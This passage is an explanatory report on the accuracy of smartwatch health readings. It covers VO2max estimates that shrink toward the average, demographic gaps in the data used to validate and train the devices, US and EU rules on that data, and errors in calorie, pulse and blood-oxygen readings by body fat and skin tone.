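Shrinkage can affect any estimate, including calories burned, but VO2max is a good test case because laboratories can measure it well and researchers have compared watches with laboratory measurements at different levels of fitness. If watches shrink their estimates toward the average, they should read too low for very fit people and too high for unfit ones.

Caserman, Yum and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Smartwatch-Based Estimation of Maximum Oxygen Uptake*, tested the Apple Watch Series 7 on 19 adults. They measured maximum oxygen uptake on an exercise bike and compared it with the watch's estimate after an outdoor run. The average error was 10.7% for people whose fitness was poor by the standards of the FRIEND registry, 14.6% for those whose fitness was good and 21.5% for those whose fitness was excellent.

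Two studies in Dublin used a treadmill instead of a bike. Lambe, O'Grady and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the accuracy of Apple Watch VO2 max measurements*, analysed 28 adults who wore various Apple Watch models. The watches read 6.07 mL too low on average, with limits of agreement from 18.26 too low to 6.11 too high. The researchers did not split the results by fitness, but 21 of the 30 people they recruited were in the top two fitness classes. The researchers suggest that algorithms developed on population data may be one reason for the low readings.

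Lambe, Schumann and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of VO2 max Estimates From Apple Watch Series 10*, analysed 35 adults with an average age of 23. The watch underestimated VO2 max by an average of 6.25 mL/kg/min. The average underestimate was 2.41 for people at or below the 70th percentile of fitness for their age and sex, and 7.79 for those at or above the 80th. The watch placed only 5 of the 35 in the right percentile band, and 18 were at least two bands off.

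A Garmin watch estimated VO2max less accurately for highly trained athletes than for moderately trained ones. In *Validity of V̇O2max estimates from the forerunner 245 smartwatch*, Engel, Masur and colleagues (2025) recruited 35 endurance athletes and divided them into the two groups at a VO2max of about 60. Each athlete did a treadmill test and two 15-minute outdoor runs. After the second run, the watch's estimates were off by an average of 2.8% for the moderately trained and 9.4% for the highly trained.

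The table gives the average VO2max of each group, in mL per kilogram per minute. The Garmin figures are from the second run.

| Study | Group | People | Laboratory | Watch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caserman and colleagues, Apple Series 7 | Poor fitness | 3 | 35.1 | 38.9 | +3.8 |
| | Good fitness | 11 | 44.8 | 41.4 | −3.4 |
| | Excellent fitness | 5 | 54.7 | 42.7 | −12.0 |
| Lambe and colleagues, Apple Series 10 | 70th percentile or lower | 10 | 48.4 | 46.0 | −2.4 |
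| | 80th percentile or higher | 25 | 52.7 | 45.0 | −7.8 |
| Engel and colleagues, Garmin | Moderately trained | 18 | 53.6 | 51.6 | −2.0 |
| | Highly trained | 17 | 67.0 | 60.8 | −6.2 |

In all three studies, the fitter the group was, the lower the watch read relative to the laboratory. The effect was most extreme for the Series 7, where groups almost 20 mL apart in the laboratory were less than 4 mL apart on the watch. For the Garmin, the difference between the two groups was about 70% as large on the watch as in the laboratory.

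The Series 10 gave the fitter group a slightly lower average VO2max than the less fit group, partly because of sex. The fitness percentiles are separate for men and women, and 16 of the 25 people in the fitter group were women, who have a lower VO2max on average. The watch read 8.55 mL too low for women and 3.82 mL too low for men, which widened the difference between the sexes from 5.8 to 10.5 mL. This would be expected if the algorithm pulls people toward the typical value for their sex, because 89% of the women but only 53% of the men were at or above the 80th percentile. Another possibility is that the watch is less accurate for women. The study is too small to tell, and neither sex nor fitness had a statistically significant effect once the other was taken into account.

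### Other explanations

The type of test matters most in the Series 7 study, because the laboratory used a bike and the watch's estimate came from running. People usually reach a higher VO2max on a treadmill, so the laboratory values were probably too low. Caserman and colleagues also stopped the test when a participant's pulse exceeded the maximum predicted from age and sex, which may have ended some tests early. Both problems make the watch's estimates look too high. They could explain why the watch seemed to overestimate the least fit people, but not why its estimates were 12 mL too low for the fittest. The real underestimate for that group was probably larger.

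The overestimate for unfit people comes from only three participants. The 95% confidence interval for their average error (the range of averages that fit the data reasonably well) runs from about 9 mL too low to 16 mL too high, which is too wide to show whether estimates for unfit people are generally too high or too low. For the five fittest people, the interval runs from about 6 to 18 mL too low. This group is also small, but the underestimate is clear, and the Garmin and Series 10 studies found errors in the same direction.

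Sorting people by their laboratory result can create a false trend. In *Comparing methods of measurement*, Bland and Altman (1995) showed that if researchers plot the difference between two methods against the standard method, they will always see a relation, even when there is none. Some of the highest laboratory results are too high by chance that day, which makes any other method look low by comparison. But laboratory tests of VO2max are too precise for this to matter much here. Lambe and colleagues put the tests' typical error at 2.58 mL in the Series 10 study. At that size, chance would account for about 0.7 mL of the 12 mL difference in the Series 7 study, and about the same amount of the 6 mL difference among Garmin's highly trained athletes.

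Bland and Altman recommend plotting the difference against the average of the two methods instead. That plot can hide shrinkage if the laboratory method is precise. *The Bland-Altman method should not be used* shows this with a simulated device that shrank differences between people to 75% of their true size. The device was right at about 25 and about 5 too low at 50, but the recommended plot showed almost no shrinkage.

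Shrinkage also shows in the spread of the estimates, which can be measured without sorting people. A calibrated estimate from imperfect signals has to vary less between people than the true values do. The standard deviation was 9.4 mL in the laboratory and 6.5 on the watch in the Series 7 study, 7.8 and 6.3 in the first Dublin study, and 8.2 and 6.6 in the Garmin study. In the Series 10 study it was higher on the watch, at 5.9 in the laboratory and 7.6 on the watch. This is partly because the watch exaggerated the difference between men and women. The volunteers were also so similar in age and fitness that the watch's random errors could outweigh the shrinkage.

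A wrong guess at maximum heart rate could make some people's estimates too low, as in the earlier example of a 40-year-old whose true maximum was 200. It can't explain the Garmin results, because Engel and colleagues entered each athlete's measured maximum into the watch and recorded the pulse with a chest strap. The highly trained athletes still got estimates about 6 mL too low. Molina-Garcia and colleagues object to entering a measured maximum in such studies because few users know theirs, so ordinary Garmin owners may get larger errors than these athletes did. For the Apple studies, a guessed maximum remains a possible cause, but it is also one of the imperfect signals that make a model shrink its estimates.

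Shrinkage alone probably doesn't account for the whole error of the Apple watches. If the signals explained 70% of the variation, an average shortfall of 6.25 mL would mean that the algorithm pulled the Series 10 volunteers toward a value of about 31 mL, which is about 21 mL below their actual average. The people on whom Apple designed the algorithm also averaged roughly 31 mL, but their average age was 53. Because the watch uses the wearer's age, the algorithm should pull 23-year-olds toward a higher value. Either the signals explain much less than 70% of the variation among young adults, or something else lowers their estimates.

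Short wear time may partly explain the errors in the independent studies, where most people wore the watch for a week or less. Apple says that estimates improve with more workouts, and its own study, which followed people for more than a year, found the watch 1.4 mL too high on average. With little data about a wearer, a sensible algorithm would rely more on what is typical for their age, sex and weight, so the shrinkage would be stronger. Apple keeps its algorithm secret, so it is unknown whether it does this. Garmin's estimates did improve slightly after the second run.

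The other half of the prediction, that watches read too high for unfit people, matters more for health, but nobody has properly tested it. Only two of the 35 people in the Series 10 study were at or below the 40th percentile, and the studies that Molina-Garcia and colleagues pooled included only active people. Apple's own validation group included people with heart failure and other illnesses, but Apple published no errors by level of fitness, and its reference values were themselves estimates. Suppose a man of 65 has a VO2max of 17, just under Apple's alert limit of 18. If the average for men his age were 30 and the watch explained 70% of the variation, his estimate would be about 21, and he would get no warning.

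## Who is missing from the data, and what must makers disclose?

Researchers have barely tested watches on some groups besides unfit people. Makers rarely say whose data trained their algorithms, but independent accuracy tests are public. In *The Representation of Different Populations in Studies*, Schipper, Djibrillah and colleagues (2026) counted who took part in these tests. They found 186 studies, published between 2015 and July 2025, that compared a consumer wearable's light-based readings with a trusted method. The studies had 8,786 participants in total, with a median of 30 per study. Most (160) tested pulse, and 25 tested blood oxygen.

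### Whom the accuracy tests included

Nearly all the studies gave their participants' age and sex, but only 54% gave body mass index. Only 19% gave skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types by how it reacts to the sun, with V and VI the darkest. Reporting is improving. One of 24 studies gave skin tone in 2019, and five of 13 did in 2025.

The median share of participants over 65 was 0%, even among the studies that did not exclude them. It was also 0% for people with obesity (a body mass index of 30 or more) and for each of the two darkest skin types. The skin tone figures come from only 19 studies with 876 participants, because many others that recorded skin tone gave just a range or an average.

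Across all the studies, older people make up 20% of participants and people with obesity 14%, but these totals come mostly from a few large studies of patients. Of an estimated 1,290 participants over 65, all but 43 were in studies of patients. Only 109 people with obesity were in the other studies. So there is some evidence on how watches perform for older people who are ill, but almost none for healthy older people.

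Researchers often had good reasons to leave people out. Many pulse studies included hard exercise, which can be dangerous for some people, and 44% of the studies excluded people with heart disease. A quarter excluded people with injuries, diseases or disabilities of the muscles and joints. No study excluded anyone for their skin tone, yet people with dark skin were still rare. Schipper and colleagues suspect that recruitment methods, the make-up of research teams and the time that studies demand of volunteers contributed to this. Location probably matters too. The list includes 54 studies from the United States, one from India and none from Africa. The reviewers searched only for papers in English, so they may have missed some work, although they rejected only three papers for their language.

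### How far to trust these shares

The shares are estimates because most studies give only an average and a standard deviation for age or body mass index. Schipper and colleagues assumed a bell curve and calculated how many participants would fall in each group, rounding any result below one person to zero.

This method can go wrong in small, lopsided samples. For example, if a study had 28 students aged 22 and two people aged 70, the average age would be 25 and the standard deviation 12. A bell curve with those values has practically nobody over 65, so the method would count zero older people instead of two. The reviewers think they more often counted too many people from the rare groups. Even a correct count of two would be too few to show whether a watch works for people in their seventies.

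Whether a group counts as underrepresented also depends on the benchmark. The reviewers expected each of the four classes of body mass index to make up an equal share of participants, about 25%. Underweight people fall short of this standard, with a median share of 3%. But only about 1.6% of the general population is underweight, so the studies include more underweight people than a random sample would. People with obesity are underrepresented by either standard, at least in the United States, where obesity is common.

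A study of how well a watch works for the public as a whole should have a sample that matches population shares, but a study that compares groups needs enough people in each, however rare they are. A sample of 30 volunteers that mirrors the population would include about three people from any group that makes up a tenth of it. Suppose a watch's errors vary between people with a standard deviation of 5 beats per minute. With three people in a group, the 95% confidence interval for the group's average error is about 12 beats either way, which is too wide to be useful. With 30 people, it is about 2 beats either way.

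### Owning, joining and staying

Training datasets are much larger than validation studies, but they also leave people out. To be included, someone has to own a device, join a study, keep sharing data and record enough of it to pass the researchers' filters.

The venture and advisory firm Rock Health surveyed 8,000 American adults in December 2025. Its report, *What's your score*, found that 46% owned a smartwatch or smart ring, up from 13% in 2015. The sample matched the census by age, sex, region, race and income, but people answered online and in English, so true ownership is probably somewhat lower. Owners of wearables or other connected devices, such as smart scales, were generally younger, richer, more urban and healthier than people who owned none.

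The survey found no such gap for sex or race. Women were as likely as men to own a device, and 53% of smartwatch owners were women. Ownership was 64% among racial and ethnic minorities and 54% among white respondents. If research data contain few women and few Black people, most of the shortfall probably arises after purchase.

A Stanford University dataset makes it possible to follow the later losses. In *OpenMHC*, Schuetz, Bai and colleagues (2026) released ten years of phone and watch recordings from My Heart Counts, a heart study that people join through an iPhone app. It is the largest collection of this kind that outside researchers can easily obtain. The table shows how many people remained after each step.

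| Step | People left |
|---|---|
| Enrolled in the app | 65,335 |
| Confirmed their email address and did not withdraw | 52,398 |
| Shared recordings from a phone or watch | 16,993 |
| Agreed to share them with researchers worldwide | 11,894 |
| Had at least one day that passed the quality filters | 5,941 |
| Had data that the forecasting tests could use | 2,737 |

Only 9% of the people who enrolled ended up in the filtered data. The largest loss was the two-thirds of active participants who shared no recordings.

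The released data covers 11,894 people. Their median age is 39, and 77% of those who gave their sex are men. Only 3,769 people gave their ethnicity, of whom 82% are white and 2.9% (109 people) are Black. The published demographics cover only the 11,894, so it is unclear how many women or Black people enrolled and then dropped out.

The age of the data explains part of the imbalance. Half of the participants first answered a survey in 2015, when 85% of new participants were men. By 2022, men made up 59% of new participants, but only 135 people joined that year. A model trained on the whole dataset therefore learns largely from men who owned an iPhone in 2015.

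Most people who shared data soon stopped. The median participant contributed eight days of data, and 13% contributed a year or more. Schuetz and colleagues cite an analysis of eight remote studies with 109,914 participants, more than half of whom stopped doing the app's tasks within a week. Racial and ethnic minorities were overrepresented among the least active participants. In the Apple Heart and Movement Study, which supplies data for many of Apple's features, 34% of participants had stopped sharing one type of watch data a year after joining. These dropouts worsened the study's existing demographic imbalances.

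### What a quality filter throws away

Researchers discard days with too little data because a model can't learn anything useful from a watch that isn't being worn. Schuetz and colleagues kept only days with at least 12 hours of estimated wear, which removed 59% of all days and about half the people. They compared people before and after this filter and concluded that it introduced no meaningful bias. Their figures mostly support this. The share of men rose from 77.1% to 78.9%, and the average age hardly changed. Requiring 18 hours would have left only 2,920 people, who were somewhat older and more often had high blood pressure or heart disease. The comparison did not cover ethnicity or disability.

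The researchers had to guess at wear time, because Apple's software doesn't record whether someone is wearing a device. They treated any stretch of more than 30 minutes without movement or a pulse reading as time when nobody was wearing or carrying it. A phone can't record the pulse of someone lying still, as a watch does, and about 4,500 of the participants had no watch on record. If one of them spent most of a day in bed, the data would look the same as if they had left the phone in the kitchen, and the filter would remove that day.

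Other filters remove unusual values. The researchers deleted pulse readings below 40 or above 200 beats per minute as implausible, so a model trained on these data has no examples of a pulse below 40. The trained runner with a resting pulse of 42 would lose any night-time readings of 38, although a pulse that slow can be harmless in an athlete. To predict body mass index, the researchers also dropped people shorter than 1.4 metres or lighter than 40 kg, which excludes many people with dwarfism. Such limits catch many typing errors and sensor faults, which the researchers can't easily tell apart from accurate readings of unusual bodies.

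Signal quality filters may similarly underrepresent people with dark skin. Melanin, the pigment that darkens skin, absorbs and scatters light, which affects the signal behind most wrist readings. A filter that keeps only clean signals may therefore discard more data from people with dark skin, leaving less of it in the training data than the number of volunteers suggests. Samsung used such a filter for a model described below, but nobody can check its effect on different skin tones because the company has no demographic data on the individuals.

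### What companies publish about their training data

Some companies describe the people in their data. *Beyond Sensor Data* (Erturk, Kamran and colleagues, 2025) presents an Apple model that learns from hourly records of steps, pulse, walking speed and other measurements, and can help predict many conditions. Apple also published a paper, updated in October 2025, on how its watch estimates sleep stages. *HiMAE* (Lee, Tanade and colleagues, 2025), by Samsung researchers, describes a model that learns from the raw light signal and is small enough to run on a watch.

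| Training data | People | Men | White | Black | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuetz and colleagues, Stanford | 11,894 | 77% | 82% | 2.9% | 42 |
| Erturk and colleagues, Apple | 161,855 | 62% | 79% | 5.7% | 41 |
| Apple, sleep stages | 858 | 50% | 75% | 20.9% | 49 |
| Lee and colleagues, Samsung | 47,644 | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The Stanford percentages leave out people who did not answer the question. In Apple's larger set, participants could choose more than one race.

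The smallest dataset is the most balanced. For the sleep feature, Apple recorded people overnight, mostly in laboratories, with sensors on the head and body, and experts labelled each half-minute of sleep. A study of this kind can recruit the people it needs, whereas the others took whoever had volunteered. Still, only about 17 of the 858 people (2%) were Asian. Apple checked the algorithm on another 166 people, who were leaner on average and had less sleep apnea (repeated pauses in breathing during sleep), so this check was probably easier than real use. Apple also tested the algorithm on 236 patients having clinical sleep tests. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its agreement with the experts was 0.55 for the patients and 0.63 for the group of 166. After a 2025 update, agreement was 0.66 and 0.68.

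That update used models Apple had built on data from its Heart and Movement Study. The paper gives no demographics for the people in that data, so the careful description of the 858 no longer covers everyone whose data was used to build the feature.

The 161,855 people in Erturk and colleagues' data come from the same Heart and Movement Study, which had more than 278,000 participants. The researchers kept only weeks in which someone wore the watch on at least five days, and only people with at least five such weeks and 90 days in the study. The remaining participants are therefore fairly committed watch wearers.

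The model's inputs also reflect a typical user. Several of its 27 variables describe walking and climbing stairs, but none counts wheelchair pushes. The researchers replaced missing values with the average of all participants and added a flag to mark each gap. Using the person's own average worked less well, perhaps because a few readings give a poor estimate of someone's usual level. For a wheelchair user without a VO2max estimate, the model would be given other people's average VO2max and would have to learn from the flag to discount it.

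Erturk and colleagues published results by age, sex and race for several tasks, which is more than most companies do. In detecting respiratory infections, their model scored 0.749 for white participants and 0.645 for Black participants (chance would give 0.5). For pregnancy, a version that also used the light signal scored 0.926 for white women and 0.713 for Black women. But the test included only about 50 weeks of data from Black women during or just after pregnancy, which could have come from just two pregnancies. The test for heart failure included about 18 Black participants with the condition. Even in a dataset of this size, some groups are too small to show whether the model works for them.

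The Stanford researchers built this kind of reporting into their benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models. They publish each model's overall score and its score for whichever of four groups it serves worst: women, men, people under 40 and people of 40 or over. Women had the lowest score for 14 of the 15 methods tested on filling gaps in a day's recording. The best method scored 64.7 overall and 63.1 for women. Schuetz and colleagues did not report results by ethnicity because too few people had stated theirs.

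A model can score similarly in every group and still make larger errors in some, because the score measures how much the model improves on a simple method within the same group. Suppose the simple method is off by 10 units for men and 20 for women, and the model is off by 5 and 10. The model halves the error in both groups and scores 50 in each, although its errors are twice as large for women. Readers need the errors for each group to see whether a model works worse for women.

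Samsung's data come from the United States, Brazil, Bangladesh and South Korea, so they probably cover a wider range of bodies than the American sets do. But Lee and colleagues at Samsung had no information on individual participants' age, sex or ethnicity, so they could not check whether their model works equally well for different groups in the training data. They acknowledge that gaps in representation can build bias into a model. Collecting data in many places is useful, but researchers can't tell how much it helped without asking each person a few questions.

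### What American rules require

All of these companies published their figures voluntarily. In the United States, what a maker has to show depends on what it sells a feature for. The FDA's general wellness policy covers low-risk products that promote a healthy lifestyle and make no claim to diagnose or treat disease. The agency does not review these products before sale, so no official sees who was in the data. Features that report pulse, sleep stages, cardio fitness, readiness scores and health ages all go without review under this policy.

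The FDA widened the policy in January 2026, six months after it sent the wearable maker WHOOP a warning letter for selling a blood pressure feature as a wellness product. Products that use light or other non-invasive methods to estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen or blood glucose can now qualify if the maker offers the numbers only for wellness. The products may not replace an authorised medical device or guide treatment. Makers must have validated any values that look like clinical ones, but they decide how to do so, and a buyer has no way of knowing whether the validation included anyone like them.

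The testing that the FDA recommends for a blood oxygen sensor depends on what its maker says it is for. In January 2025, the agency published draft guidance on pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen with light, after evidence that they can read too high on dark skin. The draft raised the suggested number of test participants from at least ten to at least 150, spread across light, medium and dark skin tones. That is five times as many people as in the median wearable study. But the draft covers only oximeters for medical purposes. If a watch measures blood oxygen with the same kind of light and its maker says the reading is for wellness, the recommendation does not apply.

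A second draft from the same month covers medical devices that use AI. The FDA recommends that makers applying for authorisation describe the people in their training and test data, explain how those people compare with the intended users, and report performance by groups such as sex, age and race. It also suggests a "model card", a short public summary of what a model does and how it was tested. The draft would apply to consumer features that the FDA reviews as medical devices, such as alerts for an irregular heart rhythm, sleep apnea or high blood pressure. FDA guidance is not binding, even when final, and makers may use another method that satisfies the law.

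The FDA can therefore review some features of a watch but not others. It reviews the alert for an irregular rhythm but not the cardio fitness estimate, although a wrong estimate can also reassure someone who is ill.

### What the European Union requires

The European Union's AI Act has a stricter rule on data, but it doesn't cover most of these features. Article 10 requires the training, validation and test data of high-risk AI systems to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for their intended purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people the system is meant to be used on. Makers must check the data for gaps and for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination.

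AI in a medical device counts as high-risk only if an independent body must assess the device before sale. European law does not treat lifestyle and well-being software as a medical device, so Article 10 does not cover an app that scores sleep or fitness. The article also does not cover medical devices in the lowest risk class, which most makers may certify themselves. A feature that looks for signs of an irregular heart rhythm would normally need an independent assessment, so Article 10 would apply to it.

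Even those makers don't have to comply yet. The Act as passed in 2024 set a deadline of August 2027 for AI in medical devices, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to August 2028.

Article 10 governs the data that makers use but does not require them to publish a description of it. Another article requires the instructions for high-risk systems to state, where appropriate, how well the systems perform for particular groups. The data need only represent the intended users, so a maker whose data include few pregnant women or few people over 80 can either recruit more of them or state that the feature is not for them. The second option is much cheaper, and it is more honest than saying nothing, provided that users see the statement before they rely on the reading.

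## How much less accurate are readings for larger bodies, darker skin, older age or disability?

Measurements so far suggest that the accuracy gap depends at least as much on the type of reading as on the person. Recent watches usually measure pulse to within a few beats per minute, for heavy people as well as lean ones. Calorie counts are much less accurate, and the errors grow with body fat. Fingertip oxygen readings run about one percentage point higher in people with dark skin, a difference that matters more than its size suggests. The evidence on older and disabled people is much thinner, and makers can warn users that a feature works badly for them only if someone has measured how badly.

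### What weakens the signal

Most watches read the pulse with green light. Each heartbeat pushes extra blood into the vessels under the sensor, and this blood absorbs some of the light, so slightly less returns. The signal is a small ripple on top of a large steady level, which depends on the skin, fat and everything else in the light's path. Engineers judge the signal by the size of the ripple relative to the steady level, since noise easily hides a small ripple.

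Melanin lies in the outer layer of the skin, so the light passes through it on the way in and again on the way out. According to Fine, Branan and colleagues (2021), in *Sources of Inaccuracy in Photoplethysmography for Continuous Cardiovascular Monitoring*, it absorbs ultraviolet light most strongly and visible light less and less from blue to red. Melanin therefore absorbs more green light than red or infrared. *Robust Prediction of Cardiorespiratory Signals from a Multimodal Physiological System* (2025) describes a test of several sensors worn together on the upper arm. Among the single sensors other than the electrical one, green light gave the smallest pulse errors for people with light and medium skin and the largest for people with dark skin. Combining the sensors reduced the average error to 2.1 beats per minute, but an ordinary watch doesn't have all of them.

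Body size probably weakens the signal more than skin tone does. *PPG-Based Heart Rate Accuracy in Hispanic Adults with Fitzpatrick III–V Skin Tones* (Kostrna, Oparina and colleagues, 2026) explains that obesity thickens the skin, thins out the smallest blood vessels, reduces blood flow in the skin and leaves the arteries deeper under the skin. It cites a computer simulation in which the relative size of the ripple fell by up to 15% between the lightest and darkest skin types, and by over 60% between normal weight and severe obesity. Age also matters, because stiffer arteries make the pulse wave less distinct.

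Movement adds noise to a watch's heart-rate readings because the watch shifts against the skin and a runner's arm swings in a steady rhythm that an algorithm can misidentify as the pulse. Comparisons between groups therefore have to separate readings by whether the person was exercising and whether their wrist was moving.

A weak signal affects some readings more than others. To count the pulse, an algorithm needs only the timing of the ripples, so they can shrink a great deal before the count goes wrong. Blood oxygen readings depend on the size of the ripples. An oximeter uses red and infrared light, which blood absorbs differently according to how much oxygen it carries, and converts the ratio between the two signals into a percentage. Anything that changes one colour's signal more than the other's can shift the result, even if both signals look clean. A study showing that a watch counts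 the pulse well on dark skin is therefore little evidence that its oxygen readings are accurate. The watch doesn't measure calories but calculates them from pulse, movement and the age, sex, height and weight that the user entered.

### Fifty-eight riders and four watches

The most direct test of calorie counts across body sizes appeared in July 2026. For *Body fat, skin tone, and the accuracy of smartwatch caloric expenditure estimates*, Kostrna, Oparina and colleagues (2026) recruited 58 Hispanic adults around a university in Miami, with an average age of 23. To get more heavy volunteers, they accepted only people with a body mass index (BMI) of 30 or above once they had 33 people below that. The final group included 25 people with a BMI of 30 or above, whose average BMI was 37.

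Each participant pedalled a recumbent bike (one with a reclined seat) for ten minutes, switching between moderate and vigorous effort every two minutes, and rested for five minutes before and after. They wore an Apple Watch Series 8, a Fitbit Sense 2, a Garmin Forerunner 955 and a Samsung Galaxy Watch 5 at the same time, two on each wrist, in randomised positions. A portable analyser connected to a mask measured the gases they breathed, from which the energy they used can be calculated. The researchers entered the same personal details into every watch.

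| Watch | Usable readings | Mean bias (kcal) | Average size of error, ignoring direction (kcal) | The same, as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 52 | +21.6 | 33.6 | 36% |
| Fitbit | 44 | +3.1 | 31.0 | 32% |
| Garmin | 51 | +68.6 | 71.5 | 78% |
| Samsung | 50 | +56.8 | 58.3 | 66% |

Comparing the last two columns suggests that the whole session used roughly 90 to 100 kcal. A Garmin wearer who burned 95 kcal would have seen about 165 on average. The article's text gives larger absolute errors, about 80 to 110 kcal. These can't be right for every watch, because an average absolute error is never larger than the square root of the average squared error, which is about 43 kcal for the Apple Watch. The table is internally consistent, so its figures are probably correct.

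Fitbit's small mean bias is misleading because it leaves out seven readings that were more than four and a half times the true value, which the researchers removed as device errors. With those readings restored, the mean bias is +128.6 kcal, the worst of the four. If the seven account for the whole change, they were about 900 kcal too high on average. The researchers had planned to exclude implausible values but chose the exact cut-offs only after looking at the data. They rightly published results with and without the excluded readings, since a Fitbit owner can't have such readings removed.

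On all four watches, the error rose with body fat, and in percentage terms it rose more steeply on the Fitbit and the Garmin than on the Apple Watch. The watches also tended to overestimate more as body fat increased. In FIU News' *The higher your body fat percentage, the less accurate your smartwatch is* (2026), Kostrna writes that on some watches the errors for people with higher body fat were about 50 to 100%, or even more. With a 100% overestimate, somebody who eats back the calories shown would eat twice what the ride used. This is a problem for people trying to lose weight, since those most likely to be trying also get the largest errors.

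The study can't show why body fat matters so much. Kostrna and colleagues suspect that makers developed their formulas on leaner people, but the formulas are secret. A plausible cause is that the formulas raise the calorie count in proportion to body weight. That makes some sense for walking, where a heavier person has more to carry. It makes less sense on a recumbent bike, because the seat carries most of the weight and fat tissue uses less energy than muscle. If this is the cause, the gap may be smaller for walking and different for swimming or lifting weights. The watches also ran in cycling mode during the ten minutes of rest, which may have inflated the percentages.

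Skin tone had no detectable effect on calorie errors. On the Fitzpatrick scale, 30 participants had type III skin, 24 had type IV, only four had type V and none had type VI. The researchers relied on participants' own descriptions of their skin because measurements with two instruments were unreliable. The finding is reasonable evidence that calorie errors don't differ much between types III and IV, but it is almost no evidence about the darkest skin.

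### The same riders' pulse

The pulse readings from these riders were far more accurate than the calorie counts. Kostrna and colleagues found that the average error, compared with a chest strap, was 2.5 beats per minute for Apple, 2.9 for Garmin, 3.4 for Samsung and 3.9 for Fitbit. An industry test standard allows errors of up to 5 beats per minute or 10%.

If the simulations are right, the riders with obesity should have had much weaker signals, but their pulse errors did not differ in size from those of lean riders. Only the direction differed slightly. Based on figures in an earlier version of *PPG-Based Heart Rate Accuracy in Diverse Populations* (2026), readings were about 0.1 beats per minute too low for lean riders and 1.2 too high for riders with obesity. The summary of that version stated that a higher body mass index increased the percentage error, although the paper's test had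 found no difference. The published summary omits that claim.

A pulse reading that is one beat too high can't make a calorie count 50 or 100% too high, so the error must come mainly from the formula that estimates calories from pulse, movement and body measurements. Better light sensors would do little for these users' calorie counts, so they need a formula that fits them.

The conditions made accurate readings easier, because the riders were young and held on to handles, which kept their wrists almost still. Hogue, Khoury and colleagues (2026), in *Advancement in wrist worn physical activity trackers*, reviewed 47 studies and found that accuracy can fall during very intense exercise, especially above about 160 beats per minute, and that some devices lose data altogether. It is still unclear whether accuracy falls further for heavier people when their arms are swinging.

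### Skin tone and the pulse

In the Miami study, people with type V skin had an average pulse error of 4.5%, against 2.9% for type III and 2.7% for type IV. After the researchers adjusted for repeated measurements of the same person, the gap was about 1.6 percentage points, or about two beats per minute at a pulse of 130. They call this result provisional because it was borderline statistically significant and came from four people.

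An earlier study of a wider range of skin tones, *Investigating sources of inaccuracy in wearable optical heart rate sensors* (Bent, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020), compared consumer and research devices across all six skin types. Errors did not rise steadily from type I to type VI, the darkest, as they should if melanin were the main cause. At rest, the average error was 10.6 beats per minute for type VI, 8.6 for type V and 9.5 overall. During activity, the error was largest for type IV (14.8) and smallest for type III (10.1). The devices are now old, and their errors were several times larger than those in Miami, so a modest effect of skin tone could have been hard to see.

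Icenhower, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the accuracy of Garmin PPG sensors on differing skin types*, found a difference between skin types in only one phase of exercise, when people sped up again after an active rest. During this phase, the watch tended to lag behind the electrocardiogram for people with lighter skin and to read relatively higher for people with darker skin. The difference was under 5 beats per minute in 71% of cases.

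*Impact of Skin Pigmentation on Pulse Oximetry Blood Oxygenation* (Singh, Bennett and colleagues, 2024) pooled four studies of wearables with 176 participants. On average, heart rate readings were too low by about one beat per minute or less in every group. But the limits of agreement were −16 to +14 beats per minute for light skin and −34 to +33 for dark skin, more than twice as wide. Errors for dark skin may therefore be larger in both directions but cancel out in the average.

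But the wide limits rest on very few people. Only one of the four studies, by Bent and colleagues, included anyone with type V or VI skin, and it had 19 such participants. The reviewers say in their summary that wearables show no significant pulse bias by skin tone. That is true of the average, but for dark skin the uncertainty around the average runs from about 9 beats per minute too low to 8 too high. Several of the reviewers worked at Verily, a health technology company. Their figures support neither the claim that wrist pulse readings work equally well on all skin nor the claim that they fail on dark skin. On current watches, at moderate effort and with a still wrist, the gap between skin tones is probably a couple of beats at most.

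### Skin tone and blood oxygen

The evidence on oxygen readings is much larger and mostly consistent. VUMC News' *Skin pigment affects oxygen monitor* (2022) describes a study of 1,024 patients on ventilators at one American hospital. When the oximeter showed an adequate 92 to 96%, blood tests found low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients. In their meta-analysis, *The accuracy of pulse oximetry in measuring oxygen saturation*, Shi, Goodall and colleagues (2022) concluded that hospital oximeters may read too high in people with dark skin. The average error met international standards, but they considered the spread of errors unacceptably wide.

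Much of this research was weak. *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation of arterial oxygen saturation* (Martin, Johns and colleagues, 2024) rated 28 of 44 studies at high risk of bias. Many studies also used race as a stand-in for skin tone, although skin tone varies a good deal among people of the same race.

Two newer studies measured skin colour with an instrument. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) tested five fingertip oximeters that England's National Health Service had lent to people with covid-19 for home use. The researchers compared over 11,000 oximeter readings with blood results from 903 patients in 24 intensive care units, where staff were taking blood samples anyway, and made sure to include many people with dark skin. On average, the readings were 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher in patients with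 dark skin than in patients with light skin, depending on the model.

Home users were told to seek medical help if their oximeter read 94% or below. The researchers therefore counted how often each model read above 94% when a blood test showed 92% or less. Depending on the model, these misses occurred in 1.2 to 26.9% of these measurements for light skin and 7.6 to 62.2% for dark skin. The miss rate was at least 2.3 times as high for dark skin on every model, and about seven times as high on one. False alarms became rarer as skin got darker.

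A bias of one point can nearly double how often an oximeter misses low oxygen, because the readings that matter lie close to a threshold. As an invented example, suppose a patient's true level is 92% and the oximeter's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. With no bias, the reading exceeds 94% about 16% of the time. If the device reads one point too high on average, the reading exceeds 94% about 31% of the time.

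The other study, EquiOx, covered 631 intensive care patients in San Francisco. The American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025) reports that the typical reading was 1.7 points too low, and that readings were too low by a smaller amount in people with darker skin. After adjustment, the difference between dark and light skin was 0.5 points. Some doctors find this reassuring. Hon and Carr-White (2026), in *The digital divide in cardiovascular care*, cite it as part of a more nuanced picture and warn against overgeneralising.

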